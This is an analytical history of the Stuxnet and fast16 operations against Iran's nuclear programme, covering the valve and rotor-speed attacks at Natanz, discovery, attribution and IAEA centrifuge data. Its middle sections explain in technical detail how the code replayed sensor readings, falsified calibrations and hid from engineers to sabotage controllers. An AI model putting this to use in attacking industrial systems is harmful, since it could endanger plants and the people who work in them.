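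SentinelOne had pointed to reports that Iran used LS-DYNA in studies relevant to weapons. Some of these reports concern the Amad Project, Iran's secret weapons programme before 2004, and others concern suspected breaches of the 2015 nuclear agreement, which banned computer models of nuclear explosive devices. A review by the Institute for Science and International Security (2024) found many "recent" Iranian studies that appeared to ignore the ban, but recent studies are not evidence of what Iranian engineers were running in 2005. Albright more usefully states that academic publications show both programs were in use in Iran at the time.

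A harder problem is the American estimate of 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003. If the work had stopped completely, Iran would have had no weapons simulations for fast16 to falsify in 2005. Israeli and German intelligence maintained that Iran revived the work in 2005. Albright believes that it continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations and no physical tests. In that case the simulations would have been nearly all that was left of the programme, and an attractive target. The attackers could also have acted on a mistaken estimate, because Western agencies still believed between 2003 and 2005 that the programme was active.

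If the United States or Israel wrote fast16 to target Iran, then fast16 and Stuxnet were probably part of one campaign. SentinelOne dated fast16 to at least five years before Stuxnet, apparently counting from Stuxnet's discovery in 2010. But according to Zero Day, Stuxnet's makers registered internet addresses for it in November 2005, less than three months after fast16 was compiled. Preparations against the enrichment plant were therefore under way before President Bush approved the operation, and the two projects overlapped. No published evidence shows that the same people worked on both or that fast16 was part of Olympic Games.

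### A video that may show a tampered run

No one has documented fast16 changing what a weapons team did. No government or laboratory has reported finding it on its computers, and no one has published a simulation known to contain errors from fast16. Symantec's view that it would "likely have delayed" a weapon is based on what the code could do. Santamarta wrote in April that fast16 had probably succeeded, but he offered no evidence from a victim.

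In June Santamarta proposed a possible example, a video of a simulated implosion. Israel's prime minister had shown the video, which came from an archive of Iranian nuclear documents that Israel obtained in 2018. Santamarta identified the software as LS-DYNA. He measured the uranium core at the start and end of the video and calculated that it had shrunk far more than he thought an early weapon design could achieve. Symantec also saw excessive compression when it tested the tampered program, and the amount was close to a value written into fast16. The colours in the video, which he took to represent pressure, also seemed to change as he would expect if the program had been tampered with.

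He calls this a possibility and says he is not qualified to judge whether the physics could explain the result without fast16. The measurements come from the images alone, and he could date the simulation only roughly. Iran's engineers might also have got too much compression from a crude model or from optimistic assumptions about uranium. A specialist with the original input files could rerun the simulation on a clean copy of LS-DYNA and compare the results.

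## How the code damaged centrifuges, 2007 to 2010

Stuxnet left much better evidence than fast16 did. Researchers have recovered four versions and can tell from the code what each was designed to do. The earliest attacked the valves around the centrifuges, and the three later ones, from 2009 and 2010, changed the speed of the rotors. It is harder to establish what happened inside the plant, because nobody has published how many of its controllers carried the code.

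Analysts understood the later attack first. Someone had uploaded the valve version to VirusTotal in November 2007, but no security company recognised it as malicious. The February 2011 edition of Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explained the speed attack in detail and mentioned a second routine that did not work and looked unfinished. Two years later, in *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues identified that routine as the remains of a complete attack in the earlier version. The attackers had started with the elaborate valve attack and moved to the simpler speed attack, the opposite of what Langner had for a time assumed.

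### Why the attackers chose the protection system

The first version of Stuxnet took over the large Siemens controllers that ran the protection system, which Natanz needed to keep enriching while centrifuges broke. Unlike a Urenco cascade, a cascade at Natanz had shut-off valves that a saboteur could close. There were 492 of them, three for each centrifuge.

The same controllers could cause a dangerous rise in pressure and were supposed to relieve it, so the attackers could create an emergency and suppress the response. Iran could not leave the system switched off for long, even if it became suspicious. The operators were also used to seeing the system isolate centrifuges, which appeared on their screens as grey dots, while running ones were green. Langner found grey dots in the official photographs of Ahmadinejad's 2008 visit, and he doubts that any Western plant manager would have released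 such pictures.

### Closing the valves

The code first checked whether it was at Natanz by comparing the labels that engineers had given to the valves and sensors with the naming scheme and 15-stage layout used there. It then scored up to eighteen cascades and selected the six that fitted best. The Institute for Science and International Security could not say why the attackers targeted only a third of a module, though it thought that smaller losses would have aroused less suspicion. The attackers may also have chosen six because one of these controllers handled up to six cascades.

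Next the code waited about 30 days for steady production. According to McDonald and colleagues, most of the pressures had to be in their normal range, and either at least one cascade had to have run for more than 35 days or all of them for a combined total of more than 297. The wait presumably ensured that the centrifuges were full of gas, because closing the valves on empty ones would have done little.

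When these conditions were met, the code recorded 21 seconds of signals from the plant's sensors. It had placed itself between the controller's normal program and the wiring to the valves and sensors, and during the attack it fed the program this recording repeatedly. The program kept running and reporting to the control room, but it was working from old signals and its commands no longer reached the valves.

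The code then closed the valves on 110 of the 164 centrifuges in each selected cascade. It left all 24 machines in the tenth stage open, because fresh gas entered there. It isolated every machine in the two stages at each end, where the enriched and the depleted gas normally left. In the stages between, it cut off between 50 and 83 percent of the machines, starting from a randomly chosen one so that the pattern changed between attacks. Gas kept flowing in but could not get out, so the pressure rose in the 54 centrifuges still connected.

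Iran's engineers had built the exhaust valves to relieve this kind of overpressure, so the attackers had to keep those shut as well. A small pressure controller at each stage opened the valve when its sensor reported too high a value. Langner thinks, with some uncertainty, that the code falsified the calibration, the rule for converting the sensor's electrical signal into a pressure, so that every signal counted as normal and the valve stayed closed. The code had to do the same to the sensors where gas entered and left the cascade, because they would otherwise have shut off the supply and raised an alarm. Langner remarked on how detailed the attackers' information about the plant must have been.

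The build-up ended when the pressure near the tenth stage reached five times its normal value, or after about two hours at most. The code then opened almost all the cascade's other valves for about three minutes, blocked any change for another seven minutes, and went back to waiting. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks most of these valves led to the dump tank, so this step would have emptied the cascade. That seems to conflict with Langner's statement that the exhaust valves stayed shut, but he may be describing only the period when the pressure was rising.

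### What the pressure did to the machines

The fivefold rise in pressure would have brought the gas close to solidifying on the rotor walls. The institute calculated that an attack could destroy up to 30 centrifuges, or 18 percent of the cascade, if the machines in the tenth stage survived. If they did not, it could destroy all 54 centrifuges still connected, or a third of the cascade.

The 110 isolated machines may not have been safe either. Operators who isolate a healthy centrifuge normally reopen its valves within a few minutes. If the valves stay shut longer, the trapped gas keeps striking the scoops, the small tubes that draw gas out of the rotor. This heats the gas, and the heat cannot escape. By-products of the heated gas could clog the scoops and make the machine work less well afterwards. The institute warned that nobody understands this case well, because it does not occur in normal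 operation.

Langner thinks the attackers had the more modest aim of straining the rotors so that they would break early, perhaps weeks after an attack. To destroy the cascades, they only had to let the pressure keep rising until the gas solidified, which would have wrecked hundreds of centrifuges for each infected controller. Instead, the code monitored the pressure closely and stopped before that point. The institute's figures show how much damage one attack could have done, so they do not contradict him.

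It is unknown whether the valve attack worked. The institute noted that up to 20 percent of the centrifuges crashed during the plant's first phase of operation, close to its own estimate of 18 percent, but added that incompetent operation could have caused the same losses. The intricate code was also risky for the attackers, because a change in the cascade's layout might have crashed the controller's program in front of the engineers.

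### Changing the speed of the rotors

The 2009 and 2010 versions attacked the smaller controllers that set the motors' speed, which required far less coordination. The code counted reports from the frequency converters that showed the motors running between 807 and 1,210 hertz, a range that includes the IR-1's nominal 1,064 hertz. Once it had counted enough, it ordered 1,410 hertz, and after 15 minutes it let normal operation resume. Almost four weeks later it ordered 2 hertz, nearly a standstill, and then 1,064 hertz again, all within 50 minutes. After almost four more weeks, it repeated the cycle, starting with the high speed.

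The danger of the high speed follows from a simple formula. In a thin spinning tube, the stress that pulls the wall apart is

σ = ρv²

where σ is the stress, ρ the density of the metal and v the speed of the wall. The wall speed rises in proportion to the frequency, so the stress rises with the square of the frequency. Going from 1,064 to 1,410 hertz multiplies it by (1,410/1,064)², or about 1.76. A speed increase of a third therefore adds 76 percent to the stress.

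Albright and Stricker (2010), in *Stuxnet Worm Targets Automated Systems for Frequency Converters*, converted the two frequencies into wall speeds of 334 and 443 metres per second. At a density of 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre, typical of strong aluminium alloys, that increase in speed raises the stress in the rotor wall from about 310 to about 550 megapascals. The higher speed is at the limit of what the IR-1's aluminium rotor can withstand, so the attackers probably chose it with that limit in mind. An official also told Albright and Stricker that Iran often ran its machines at 1,002 hertz to reduce breakage. For a rotor that normally turned at that speed, the attack would have almost doubled the stress.

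The rotors may not have reached full speed, because the 15 minutes included acceleration time, which Langner puts at several minutes, and a separate safety system could have intervened. Langner doubts that the first burst destroyed most of the machines, since the attackers had prepared a different attack for the following month and would have expected some rotors to survive until then.

Slowing the rotors was also dangerous. A rotor had to pass through its bending frequencies on the way down and again on the way up, and it could break each time. Any gas left in a slowing rotor could also unbalance it. Plants normally empty their centrifuges before letting them run down, and Symantec's Eric Chien told Albright and Stricker that he had found nothing in the code to prevent this. Even rotors that survived would have stopped enriching. Zetter (2025) explained in *Fully Operational*, her testimony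 to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives, that the isotopes already separated would have mixed again, leaving Iran with less enriched uranium than it expected, and at a lower level of enrichment.

Published accounts of this attack give different figures.

| | Symantec | Langner | Zetter |
|---|---|---|---|
| High speed | 1,410 hertz, 15 minutes | 84,600 revolutions per minute (1,410 hertz), 15 minutes | 1,400 hertz, 15 minutes |
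| Low speed | 2 hertz and back to 1,064, 50 minutes in all | 120 revolutions per minute (2 hertz) and back, 50 minutes in all | 2 hertz for 50 minutes |
| Wait before the first attack | About 13 days | Not given | 26 days |
| Interval between attacks | About 27 days | About a month | 13 days |
| Readings during the attack | Normal program halted | Last values frozen | Recorded values replayed |

Symantec's dossier gives the numbers needed to check its intervals. The code started a counter at 1,187,136 and attacked soon after the counter reached 2,299,104. The counter rose by at most 60 a minute, and at that rate the first wait was just under 13 days. It restarted from zero after each attack, so later waits were about 26.6 days. Zetter gives almost the same two figures but in the wrong order, which looks like a slip.

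With these intervals, the code interfered with a cascade for 65 minutes in roughly 53 days, or less than 0.1 percent of the time. An engineer who inspected a motor at a random moment would almost certainly have found it running normally.

### Two ways of hiding the attack

Sources disagree about the last row of the table, which covers how the code deceived the operators. Many accounts, including Zetter's, say both attacks replayed recorded readings. Langner calls this the most common technical misconception about Stuxnet. He found the replay only in the valve attack and says the smaller controllers could not have run it in that form.

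During the speed attack, the code suspended the controller's normal program, so any display of the speed would have frozen at the last normal value. Pressure varies more and operators watch it more closely, so a frozen pressure reading would have been riskier than a fluctuating recording.

Symantec also reports that the code halted the normal program, which supports Langner. The confusion may have arisen because the speed attack did record data for weeks. It used the data to decide when to attack and to keep the motors turning in the same direction, but Symantec does not describe it playing the data back to the control room.

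The code also hid itself from engineers who used an infected computer to inspect a controller. When they read the controller's program, the code removed its own additions from what they saw. If they erased the program and loaded a fresh copy from the same computer, it infected the new copy too. An engineer could have done the obvious checks and concluded that the software was sound. Using a clean computer would have avoided both problems, but nobody had a reason to suspect the infected one.

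The speed attack was still much easier to notice. It blocked the normal program for up to an hour, leaving signs that an experienced engineer could find with ordinary diagnostic tools. Langner adds that the staff could have heard the sound of the hall change as an entire cascade slowed from 63,000 revolutions per minute almost to a stop, though they wore ear protection.

### Why wear was better than wreckage

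Both attacks did less damage to the plant than the code could have done. Langner argues that a more destructive attack would not have delayed Iran much longer, mainly because Iran always had at least half as many spare centrifuges as running ones. He estimates that destroying every running machine at once would have set Iran back no more than two years, about the same as his estimate for the slow attack. He also points out that Pakistan lost 4,000 centrifuges in an earthquake in 1981 and still built a bomb.

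Sudden destruction would also have revealed the attack. Hundreds of simultaneous failures must have a common cause, and Langner thinks Iranian engineers would have found it fairly easily by examining the wreckage. They could then have cleaned the controllers and used the spares. Scattered failures would have sent them looking for bad bearings, impure materials or careless assembly, all of which they did have. Each month of searching delayed the plant without further effort by the attackers, and might have convinced the engineers that they were not up to the job. Zetter similarly infers from the repeated, partial attacks that the aim was to slow enrichment until diplomacy could bring Iran to negotiate.

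This approach had disadvantages for the attackers. The plant kept producing enriched uranium between attacks, and Iran could replace broken machines as it always had. The attackers also had difficulty measuring their success, because the failures they caused looked like ones that would have happened anyway. And they gave up control over the outcome, since Langner found no function in the code that would have let them call off the attack.

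He estimates that neither method could have delayed Iran by more than two years, but this depends on how fast Iran could have installed its spare centrifuges. A spare has to be placed in the cascade, connected and run up to full speed without failing. If that would have taken longer than he assumes, the attackers gave up more delay than he thinks.

It is unclear how restrained the second attack was. Langner notes that it left the protection system working, although the attackers already had code that could have disabled it. When a rotor broke, the valves still isolated it and saved its neighbours. But the Institute for Science and International Security concluded that the speed attack destroyed most of the centrifuges in each cascade it hit, and that Iran then removed many machines at once, which IAEA inspectors could see. The institute inferred that the attackers replaced the valve attack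 to destroy more centrifuges. If so, they were trying less hard to make the losses look like the result of ordinary poor quality. Alternatively, they may have misjudged how much stress the rotors could withstand.

### From one visitor to many laptops

The attackers changed how they delivered the code when they changed how it did damage. The valve version could spread only inside project files, in which engineers store the programs for Siemens controllers. A computer became infected when someone opened such a file in the Siemens engineering software. Few people in a plant have that software, so the code reached few computers and attracted little notice. But someone had to get it onto one of those computers first, and in 2007 the AIVD's agent apparently did so.

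The version compiled on 22 June 2009 could also spread through memory sticks and local networks, and it infected Windows computers that had no Siemens software. It exploited flaws that Microsoft had not yet fixed. From early 2010 the code also carried stolen digital certificates, which made parts of it look like legitimate software. These additions let the attackers rely on contractors to carry the code across the air gap, so they no longer needed a person who could reach the right computer.

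*An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon*, an excerpt from Zetter's 2014 book, names four of the five companies. The code reached Foolad Technic about twelve hours after the attackers compiled it. Behpajooh, an engineering firm in Esfahan, followed within a week. The code reached Neda Industrial Group and a company believed to be Control Gostar Jahed in July. Behpajooh did not mention Natanz on its website, but said it had installed the same kinds of Siemens equipment at a steel plant.

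The attackers infected some of their targets more than once. Symantec does not name the companies, but the time of Behpajooh's infection matches that of one the attackers infected again in March and May 2010. The March infection there spread further than any other. Symantec traced 12,000 infections to ten starting points in the five organisations.

These companies did not know they were carrying Stuxnet, but one of them noticed a problem. On 22 July 2009 an engineer at Neda wrote on a Siemens user forum that every PC in his company was showing the same error in a Siemens file. He had worked out that memory sticks spread the error but CDs and DVDs did not, and he suspected a virus. His colleagues scanned for one and found nothing, and the discussion ended without an answer.

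The new method probably got the code into Natanz, but the attackers could not control where else it went, because the contractors had other customers, and those customers had contractors of their own. In her testimony, Zetter called the added ways of spreading reckless and blamed them for the code's discovery in 2010.

### New priorities or lost access

Langner believes that between 2008 and 2009 the people running the operation realised they were testing a new kind of weapon, and that this mattered more than delaying Iran. In his view, avoiding discovery then became less important. Exposure might even be useful, because a state can't display code at a military parade, and a discovered attack would show the world what American code could do. He suspects that the original specialists in industrial control had to hand over to a larger organisation with a stock of Windows flaws and stolen certificates.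 He places that organisation's centre in Maryland, where the NSA has its headquarters.

As evidence, he points out that the later code was cruder and lacked the replay. It also still contained the disabled valve attack, which careful attackers would have removed because it gave analysts their best evidence for identifying the target. McDonald and colleagues found that the early and late versions relied on code bases different enough to suggest different developers. That fits a handover but does not show what the new team wanted. Langner says he does not know whether anyone intended the exposure, and most of his case about motives is a guess from the style of the code.

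The attackers may instead have lost their access to the plant. Langner also raises this possibility. He writes that the new means of spreading suggest either that the attackers could no longer infect the computers of authorised staff directly, or that they had no access to the outside firms that had installed the motor controls. The Dutch engineer died five months before the new version appeared, which fits this explanation, though other agents may have remained.

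The attackers may also have turned to the simpler attack because they lost access to the plant. The valve routine depended on the exact arrangement of stages, valves and sensors, and they could not have kept it up to date without someone inside to report changes. For the speed routine, they needed to know only the type of converter and the normal range of the motors. But McDonald and colleagues and the Institute for Science and International Security both suggest that the attackers may have dropped the valve attack simply because it had done too little.

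The attackers may also have let the code spread to gather intelligence. Whenever the later versions found an internet connection, they sent the names and addresses of infected computers back to the attackers. Langner points out that this could have revealed the contractors' other clients, and perhaps secret nuclear sites that the attackers did not know about. If that was their reason, the attackers accepted a greater risk of exposure in order to collect this information, and need not have wanted to show off a weapon.

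The dates in the first version suggest that some of the change was planned. The makers programmed that version to stop contacting their servers on 11 January 2009 and to stop spreading on 4 July 2009. The new version appeared twelve days before the second date. A copy of the first version was on VirusTotal by November 2007, so its makers had chosen both dates long before the Dutch engineer died. The limits may have been a routine precaution, because later versions also had a cut-off date, in June 2012. But the attackers would have needed a new version in the summer of 2009 regardless of who was in charge or who could still enter the plant, so the timing supports neither reading. The change in delivery is better evidence. It fits lost access more easily than a wish for publicity, because the attackers still took the trouble to choose companies that might lead them to Natanz.

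## Discovery and attribution, 2010 to 2013

In June 2010 a customer in Iran complained to VirusBlokAda, a small Belarusian antivirus company, about computers that kept crashing and restarting. Sergey Ulasen, who handled the company's harder cases, first suspected a badly configured copy of Windows or a clash between two programs. But many computers on the network had the same fault, including some with freshly installed Windows, so he concluded that malware had infected them.

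Eugene Kaspersky interviewed Ulasen for *The Man Who Found Stuxnet* (2011) after hiring him, and Ulasen's account involves a good deal of luck. The Iranian partner who reported the crashes was a security specialist and a friend of Ulasen's. When neither he nor the support desk could solve the problem, he messaged Ulasen directly, and Ulasen spent much of a wedding party on the phone with him. The following Monday, Ulasen connected to an infected computer from Belarus and eventually found the code. He did not name the customer, but the computer was not one of the isolated machines that ran the centrifuges, since he could connect to it from abroad.

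The code used a Windows flaw that Microsoft had not fixed, and it carried a genuine certificate belonging to Realtek, a hardware company. Ulasen contacted both companies and got no proper answer from either. He then published his findings, and on 15 July the journalist Brian Krebs brought them to a wider audience in *Experts Warn of New Windows Shortcut Flaw* (2010).

The first people to look at the code took it for a spying tool. Frank Boldewin, an independent researcher, noticed that it searched for Siemens software used to run factories and power plants, and told Krebs that it looked "made for espionage". Sean (2010), of the Finnish security company F-Secure, came to the same view that day in *Espionage Attack Uses LNK Shortcut Files*. It was a reasonable guess, since a program that looks for control software might be meant to steal a plant's designs. Three weeks later Symantec reported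 that the code could also change the programs on industrial controllers and hide the changes.

Parts of the attack had been visible for a long time. According to Symantec's timeline, another piece of malware was using the same Windows flaw in November 2008, and a security magazine described a second flaw, in the printing system, in April 2009. Microsoft fixed the first in August 2010 and the second in September. Symantec's own products had detected Stuxnet before the company named it, but only under the general label "Trojan Horse", which was reason enough for a user to delete the file but not for anyone to study it.

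### Sixty percent in Iran

On 20 July Symantec began recording the messages that infected computers sent to the attackers' servers. By 29 September it had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60 percent of them in Iran. The count excluded computers without an internet connection, so it could not have included the controls at Natanz. It probably understated Iran's share, because new infections there stopped appearing on 22 August, most likely because Iran had blocked connections to the attackers' servers.

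A log inside the code was better evidence of the target than a country's infection count, which can also be high because people there share memory sticks and neglect updates. Each copy recorded which computers it had passed through and when, back to the first one. Symantec collected 3,280 copies and used their logs to trace them to the five companies that the attackers had infected, all of which had a presence in Iran.

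The logs also cast doubt on a common explanation of how the code escaped. Kamiński writes that it got out of Natanz, probably because of a bug in a new version. But the infections Symantec traced started at the five contractors. They carried some 1,800 different network names, which Symantec attributes to the contractors' work with partner organisations. The code could have spread around the world from the contractors without ever leaving Natanz. Symantec had only a small sample of copies, so some infections may still have come from the plant.

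### One target, but the wrong plant

On 16 September Langner and two colleagues announced that Stuxnet was built to attack a single target. They inferred this from the code alone, which compared each control system it reached with a detailed description of its target and did nothing unless they matched. Reports from other victims supported their conclusion. In October Schneier (2010) wrote in *The Story Behind The Stuxnet Virus* that Siemens knew of 14 infected control systems, many in Germany, and that he had heard of no physical damage.

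The description in the code did not include the plant's name. Langner guessed that it was Bushehr, Iran's first nuclear power station, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Stuxnet worm mystery*. The station used Siemens equipment, it was behind schedule, and Russian contractors came and went with memory sticks. He had also found a 2009 press photograph of a screen at Bushehr with a warning about its Siemens software, which he took to mean that the software was unlicensed and wrongly set up.

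Frank Rieger, a researcher at a Berlin encryption company, argued that the target was Natanz. The code seemed designed to repeat one intrusion across many identical units. Natanz had thousands of identical centrifuges, while a power station has different controllers for different jobs. Rieger also pointed to IAEA figures that showed a 15 percent drop in the number of working centrifuges. He was right about the plant, but at least one of his clues was wrong. He thought the code had probably stopped spreading in July 2009, but Symantec's logs include new infections from the spring of 2010.

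The press preferred the theory that the target was Iran's nuclear power plant at Bushehr. Schneier complained that this theory had begun as a rumour and lost its caveats as it passed from the computer press to the newspapers. People then found more evidence for it, such as the word "myrtus" in the code. Myrtus means myrtle, and the Hebrew for myrtle is Hadassah, another name for the biblical Queen Esther, who saved the Jews of Persia. Some took this as an Israeli signature. It is very weak evidence, since the word may be there by accident. The security company Kaspersky (2010) said it had not seen enough evidence to identify the attackers or the target.

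Iranian officials confirmed that staff computers at Bushehr were infected, according to IT Pro's *Researchers make Stuxnet breakthrough*. But so were tens of thousands of other computers in Iran.

### Matching the code to Natanz

On 12 November Symantec announced that the speed attack looked for frequency converters from two manufacturers, Vacon in Finland and Fararo Paya in Tehran. Symantec had needed outside help to identify them, according to IT Pro. The code also contained the frequencies the attackers wanted the motors to run at, but a software analyst had no way of knowing what kind of machine would break at 1,410 hertz.

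The Institute for Science and International Security recognised the IR-1's limit and its nominal speed. According to Albright and colleagues, a government official who followed Iran's programme had given the institute the nominal figure, 1,064 hertz, in mid-2008. That was two years before anyone had analysed the code, so the analysis could not have influenced the official.

Even so, Albright and Stricker did not think the match settled the question. Converters of this type also drive vacuum pumps in high-technology industry, and nobody outside Iran could say whether Fararo Paya supplied the enrichment programme. In December the institute added the IAEA's centrifuge counts to the evidence. In one module at Natanz, twelve of the eighteen cascades were enriching uranium in June 2009, the month the attackers released the first speed version. By February 2010 Iran had disconnected eleven of the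 eighteen. Badly made centrifuges could have caused this, but the institute could not see why they would have taken so long to fail.

The layout of the cascades was a much closer match. Symantec's *Updated W32.Stuxnet Dossier Available* reported that the second, disabled routine expected six groups of 164 devices. According to the IAEA's reports, a cascade at Natanz had 164 centrifuges. Langner's *Applying Aqazadeh's revelations to Stuxnet forensic analysis* (2011) also compared the code with the stages within a cascade. Aghazadeh, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, had said in a 2006 television interview that each cascade had 15 stages. Scientists had used this and other details he gave to calculate the ideal number of centrifuges in each stage. Langner found a list in the code that sorted the numbers 1 to 164 into 15 groups whose sizes closely matched the calculated ones, but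 in roughly the reverse order. The largest group, of 24, was fifth in the calculation and tenth in the code.

The interview slightly weakens the layout as evidence of a spy. If outside scientists could calculate an approximate cascade from what Aghazadeh had said, the attackers could too. But they could not have calculated how Iran's engineers labelled the valves and sensors, and the first version of the code checked those labels too.

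By the end of 2010, Langner (2010) considered it beyond reasonable doubt that the code was meant to delay Iran's enrichment by breaking centrifuges. He also thought that very few organisations could have written it. Symantec estimated that the work might have taken five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. Many companies could pay for a team of that size, but Langner's argument rested on the inside knowledge and testing that the code required, which pointed to a government, though not to a particular one.

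### What Iran admitted

On 23 November 2010 the IAEA reported an unexplained halt to enrichment at Natanz. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) asked the same day, in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report*, whether Stuxnet was the cause. That day Ali Akbar Salehi, then head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, also told the state news agency that Westerners had sent a virus to the country's nuclear sites "one year and several months ago". He said Iran had found it exactly where it was meant to penetrate and had stopped it before it did any harm.

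President Ahmadinejad contradicted Salehi within a week. He told reporters that Iran's enemies had used software to cause problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges". Neither man said that Stuxnet had struck Natanz. Salehi's date fits the release of the code in June 2009, so Iran had evidently investigated. But his claim that Iran caught the code before it did damage is hard to believe. Iran would then have had every reason to warn its contractors, yet the attackers infected some of them again in the spring of 2010.

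Ulasen heard nothing official from Iran. When he later met senior Iranian computing officials in Minsk, they behaved as if they had never heard of the incident. The friend who had helped him asked never to be named publicly.

### The story from Washington

In June 2012 David Sanger's article and book made public the operation's name (Olympic Games), the roles of two presidents, and the partnership between the NSA and Unit 8200. His anonymous sources included American, European and Israeli officials. The Washington Post published a similar account that month. Digital News Asia's *Mikko's world* states that the two newspapers "confirmed" who had written the code, which is too strong a word for reporting based on anonymous sources.

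The Justice Department investigated the leak. In October 2016 General Cartwright, who had helped bring the plan to Bush, pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents about his conversations with Sanger and another reporter. Prosecutors did not charge him with leaking, and he denied being the source of the story. Obama pardoned him in January 2017. The case indirectly supports Sanger's account, because prosecutors would have had little reason to pursue officials over invented secrets, but it doesn't show which of his details were right.

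The Post and the Times also attributed Flame, a program for collecting data, to the United States and Israel. A third program, Duqu, had become known in 2011. Ulasen was sure that its makers had worked from Stuxnet's source code, the version that programmers write and edit. Outsiders had only the finished program, so Duqu probably came from the same team or from someone the team had shared the code with. *A Fierce Domain*, a history of conflict in cyberspace, likewise treats Stuxnet as the centrepiece of a wider campaign because three pieces of malware shared features.

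Duqu and Flame are good evidence that the people who attacked Natanz also ran a large spying effort, but weaker evidence of how they learned about the plant. Duqu's makers borrowed from Stuxnet, so at least some of their work came after it and may have served a later operation. Nobody has shown that either program collected the plans of the cascades.

### The version nobody had noticed

In February 2013, McDonald and colleagues published an analysis of the valve version that supported part of Sanger's account. Sanger's sources had described attacks under Bush, but the oldest copy of Stuxnet known until then dated from June 2009, five months into Obama's presidency. The valve version's code dated from 2007, when Bush was still in office.

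The valve version is also the best evidence of how hard the attack was to detect from inside the plant. Langner (2013) believes nobody would have discovered it without its successor. A copy was on VirusTotal, but specialists did not recognise it until they had learned what to look for from the later versions. The engineers at Natanz were misled by false readings and, as far as anyone has reported, never found it.

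The later versions were discovered because they spread to thousands of ordinary office computers and made some of them crash. Keeping the code inside the plant would have avoided this. Outsiders could then identify the target because they had information the code could not falsify, such as the IAEA's own centrifuge counts and a rotor speed recorded two years earlier.

### How firm the attribution is

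Neither government has acknowledged the operation, and WTOP (2026) reported in July that nobody had claimed responsibility. The governments' silence is little evidence either way, because American law defines covert action as activity in which the government does not intend its role to be apparent or publicly acknowledged. Iran never complained to an international body, according to Kamiński, so no court or tribunal has tested the evidence.

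Most specialists now consider the attribution settled. When Kim Zetter was asked on the podcast Darknet Diaries whether anyone knows who was responsible, she answered, "Oh, we know. It was the US and Israel." The case for American involvement is very strong. Officials described it to Sanger, the Justice Department investigated them for doing so, and intelligence sources in another country later gave Dutch reporters a compatible account. The evidence for Israel's part depends more on anonymous sources alone, though they include Israelis and nobody has offered a serious alternative. It is much less certain how the two countries divided the work and which of them wrote the version that escaped.

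## How much time Iran lost

The people who ordered the attacks wanted to slow Iran down, and analysts still disagree about whether they succeeded. Estimates range from a two-year delay to a net gain for Iran, although nearly all of them use the same reports, which IAEA inspectors made every few months. These reports recorded how many centrifuges Iran had installed at Natanz, how many it was feeding with gas, and how much enriched uranium it had made.

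### What the inspectors counted

Most of the figures in the table come from the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) and from reports in the same series dated February 2009, February 2010 and November 2010. The machine count for late 2008 comes from World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on Iran, Syria*, and the May 2009 figures come from Albright and Shire's *IAEA Report on Iran* (2009). The 2011 figures come from Jones's *What Cyber Attack?* (2011) and from Albright and Walrond. Weights are for uranium hexafluoride, which is about two-thirds uranium by weight. The last column shows the average monthly growth in total product since the previous row.

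| Date | Centrifuges installed | Centrifuges enriching | Total product since 2007 (kg) | Output per month (kg) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | about 3,800, with 2,132 being added | about 3,800 | 839 | |
| 1 February 2009 | 5,537 | 3,936 | 1,010 | 69 |
| End of May 2009 | 7,052 | 4,920 | 1,339 | 83 |
| 2 November 2009 | 8,692 | 3,936 | 1,763 | 85 |
| End of January 2010 | 8,610 | 3,772 | 2,065 | 101 |
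| 5 November 2010 | 8,426 | up to 4,816 | 3,183 | 124 |
| February 2011 | about 8,000 | up to 5,184 | 3,606 | 133 |
| Summer 2011 | about 8,000 | about 6,000 | not given | about 150 |

The drop in the number of installed centrifuges understates the damage. The total fell by only 82 between November 2009 and January 2010, when Iran seems to have suffered most of its losses. By the end of January, Iran had disconnected centrifuges in eleven cascades of the plant's second module, A26. Those cascades held 1,804 machines, and Albright and colleagues estimate that Iran replaced about 1,000. Iran was also removing centrifuges from two cascades in the third module, which had not yet started running, possibly to use them as spares.

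The output figures also have a weakness, because between inventories they rely on Iran's own estimates. In November 2008 the IAEA reported 630 kilograms of product, but inspectors then checked the stock and found 839. Comparing only verified totals is safer. Iran made about 80 kilograms a month between the inventories of November 2008 and November 2009, and about 123 a month between those of November 2009 and October 2010. Output therefore did rise by about half, just after Iran had lost a thousand centrifuges.

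### Why output rose while machines failed

Most of the centrifuges that Iran removed that winter had not been enriching anything. Iran cut the number of A26 cascades it was feeding from twelve to ten by August 2009. By early November it was feeding only six, and the other twelve were spinning empty. It was still feeding six at the end of January, so the eleven it had disconnected were probably all empty. The speed attack checked only how fast the motors were running, so it could have hit an empty cascade as easily as a full one.

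That explains why the losses did not cut production, but not why production grew. Albright and Walrond measured the work done by each enriching centrifuge in separative work units (SWU), the industry's standard measure of enrichment work. Through most of 2009, the average was between 0.5 and 0.6 SWU a year. From late November until the following August, it was about 0.9. They suggest that the machines that kept running had always been the better ones, since most were in the older first module.

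This can only be part of the answer, because Iran was feeding 24 cascades at the start of November and 23 at the end of January, probably almost all the same ones, and their performance still jumped. Broken machines may account for some of the change. The IAEA counted by cascade, so a centrifuge that had crashed inside a working cascade could still be included in the total and lower the average. If Iran replaced those machines over the winter, perhaps with the ones it was taking from the third module, the average would have risen quickly. Nobody has published maintenance records that would confirm this.

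The improvement did not last. Iran expected to get one kilogram of product from every ten kilograms of gas, and by 2011 it needed thirteen. It was using about 5,860 centrifuges to make what 4,820 would have made a year earlier. Albright and Walrond offer several possible reasons: Iran had brought the damaged module back into use, many machines were nearly five years old, and the attacks may have strained rotors without breaking them at once. If strained rotors contributed, the code was still reducing Iran's output in 2011, and no count of broken centrifuges from 2010 would include that loss.

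### Other reasons for a centrifuge to stop

An estimate of Stuxnet's damage has to subtract the centrifuges that would have failed anyway. In November 2009 Iran had 36 cascades spinning, or 5,904 machines. Officials close to the IAEA described a failure rate of ten percent a year, at which Iran would have lost about 150 machines in three months. At twenty percent it would have lost about 300. A loss of 1,000 is well above both figures, so something unusual probably happened.

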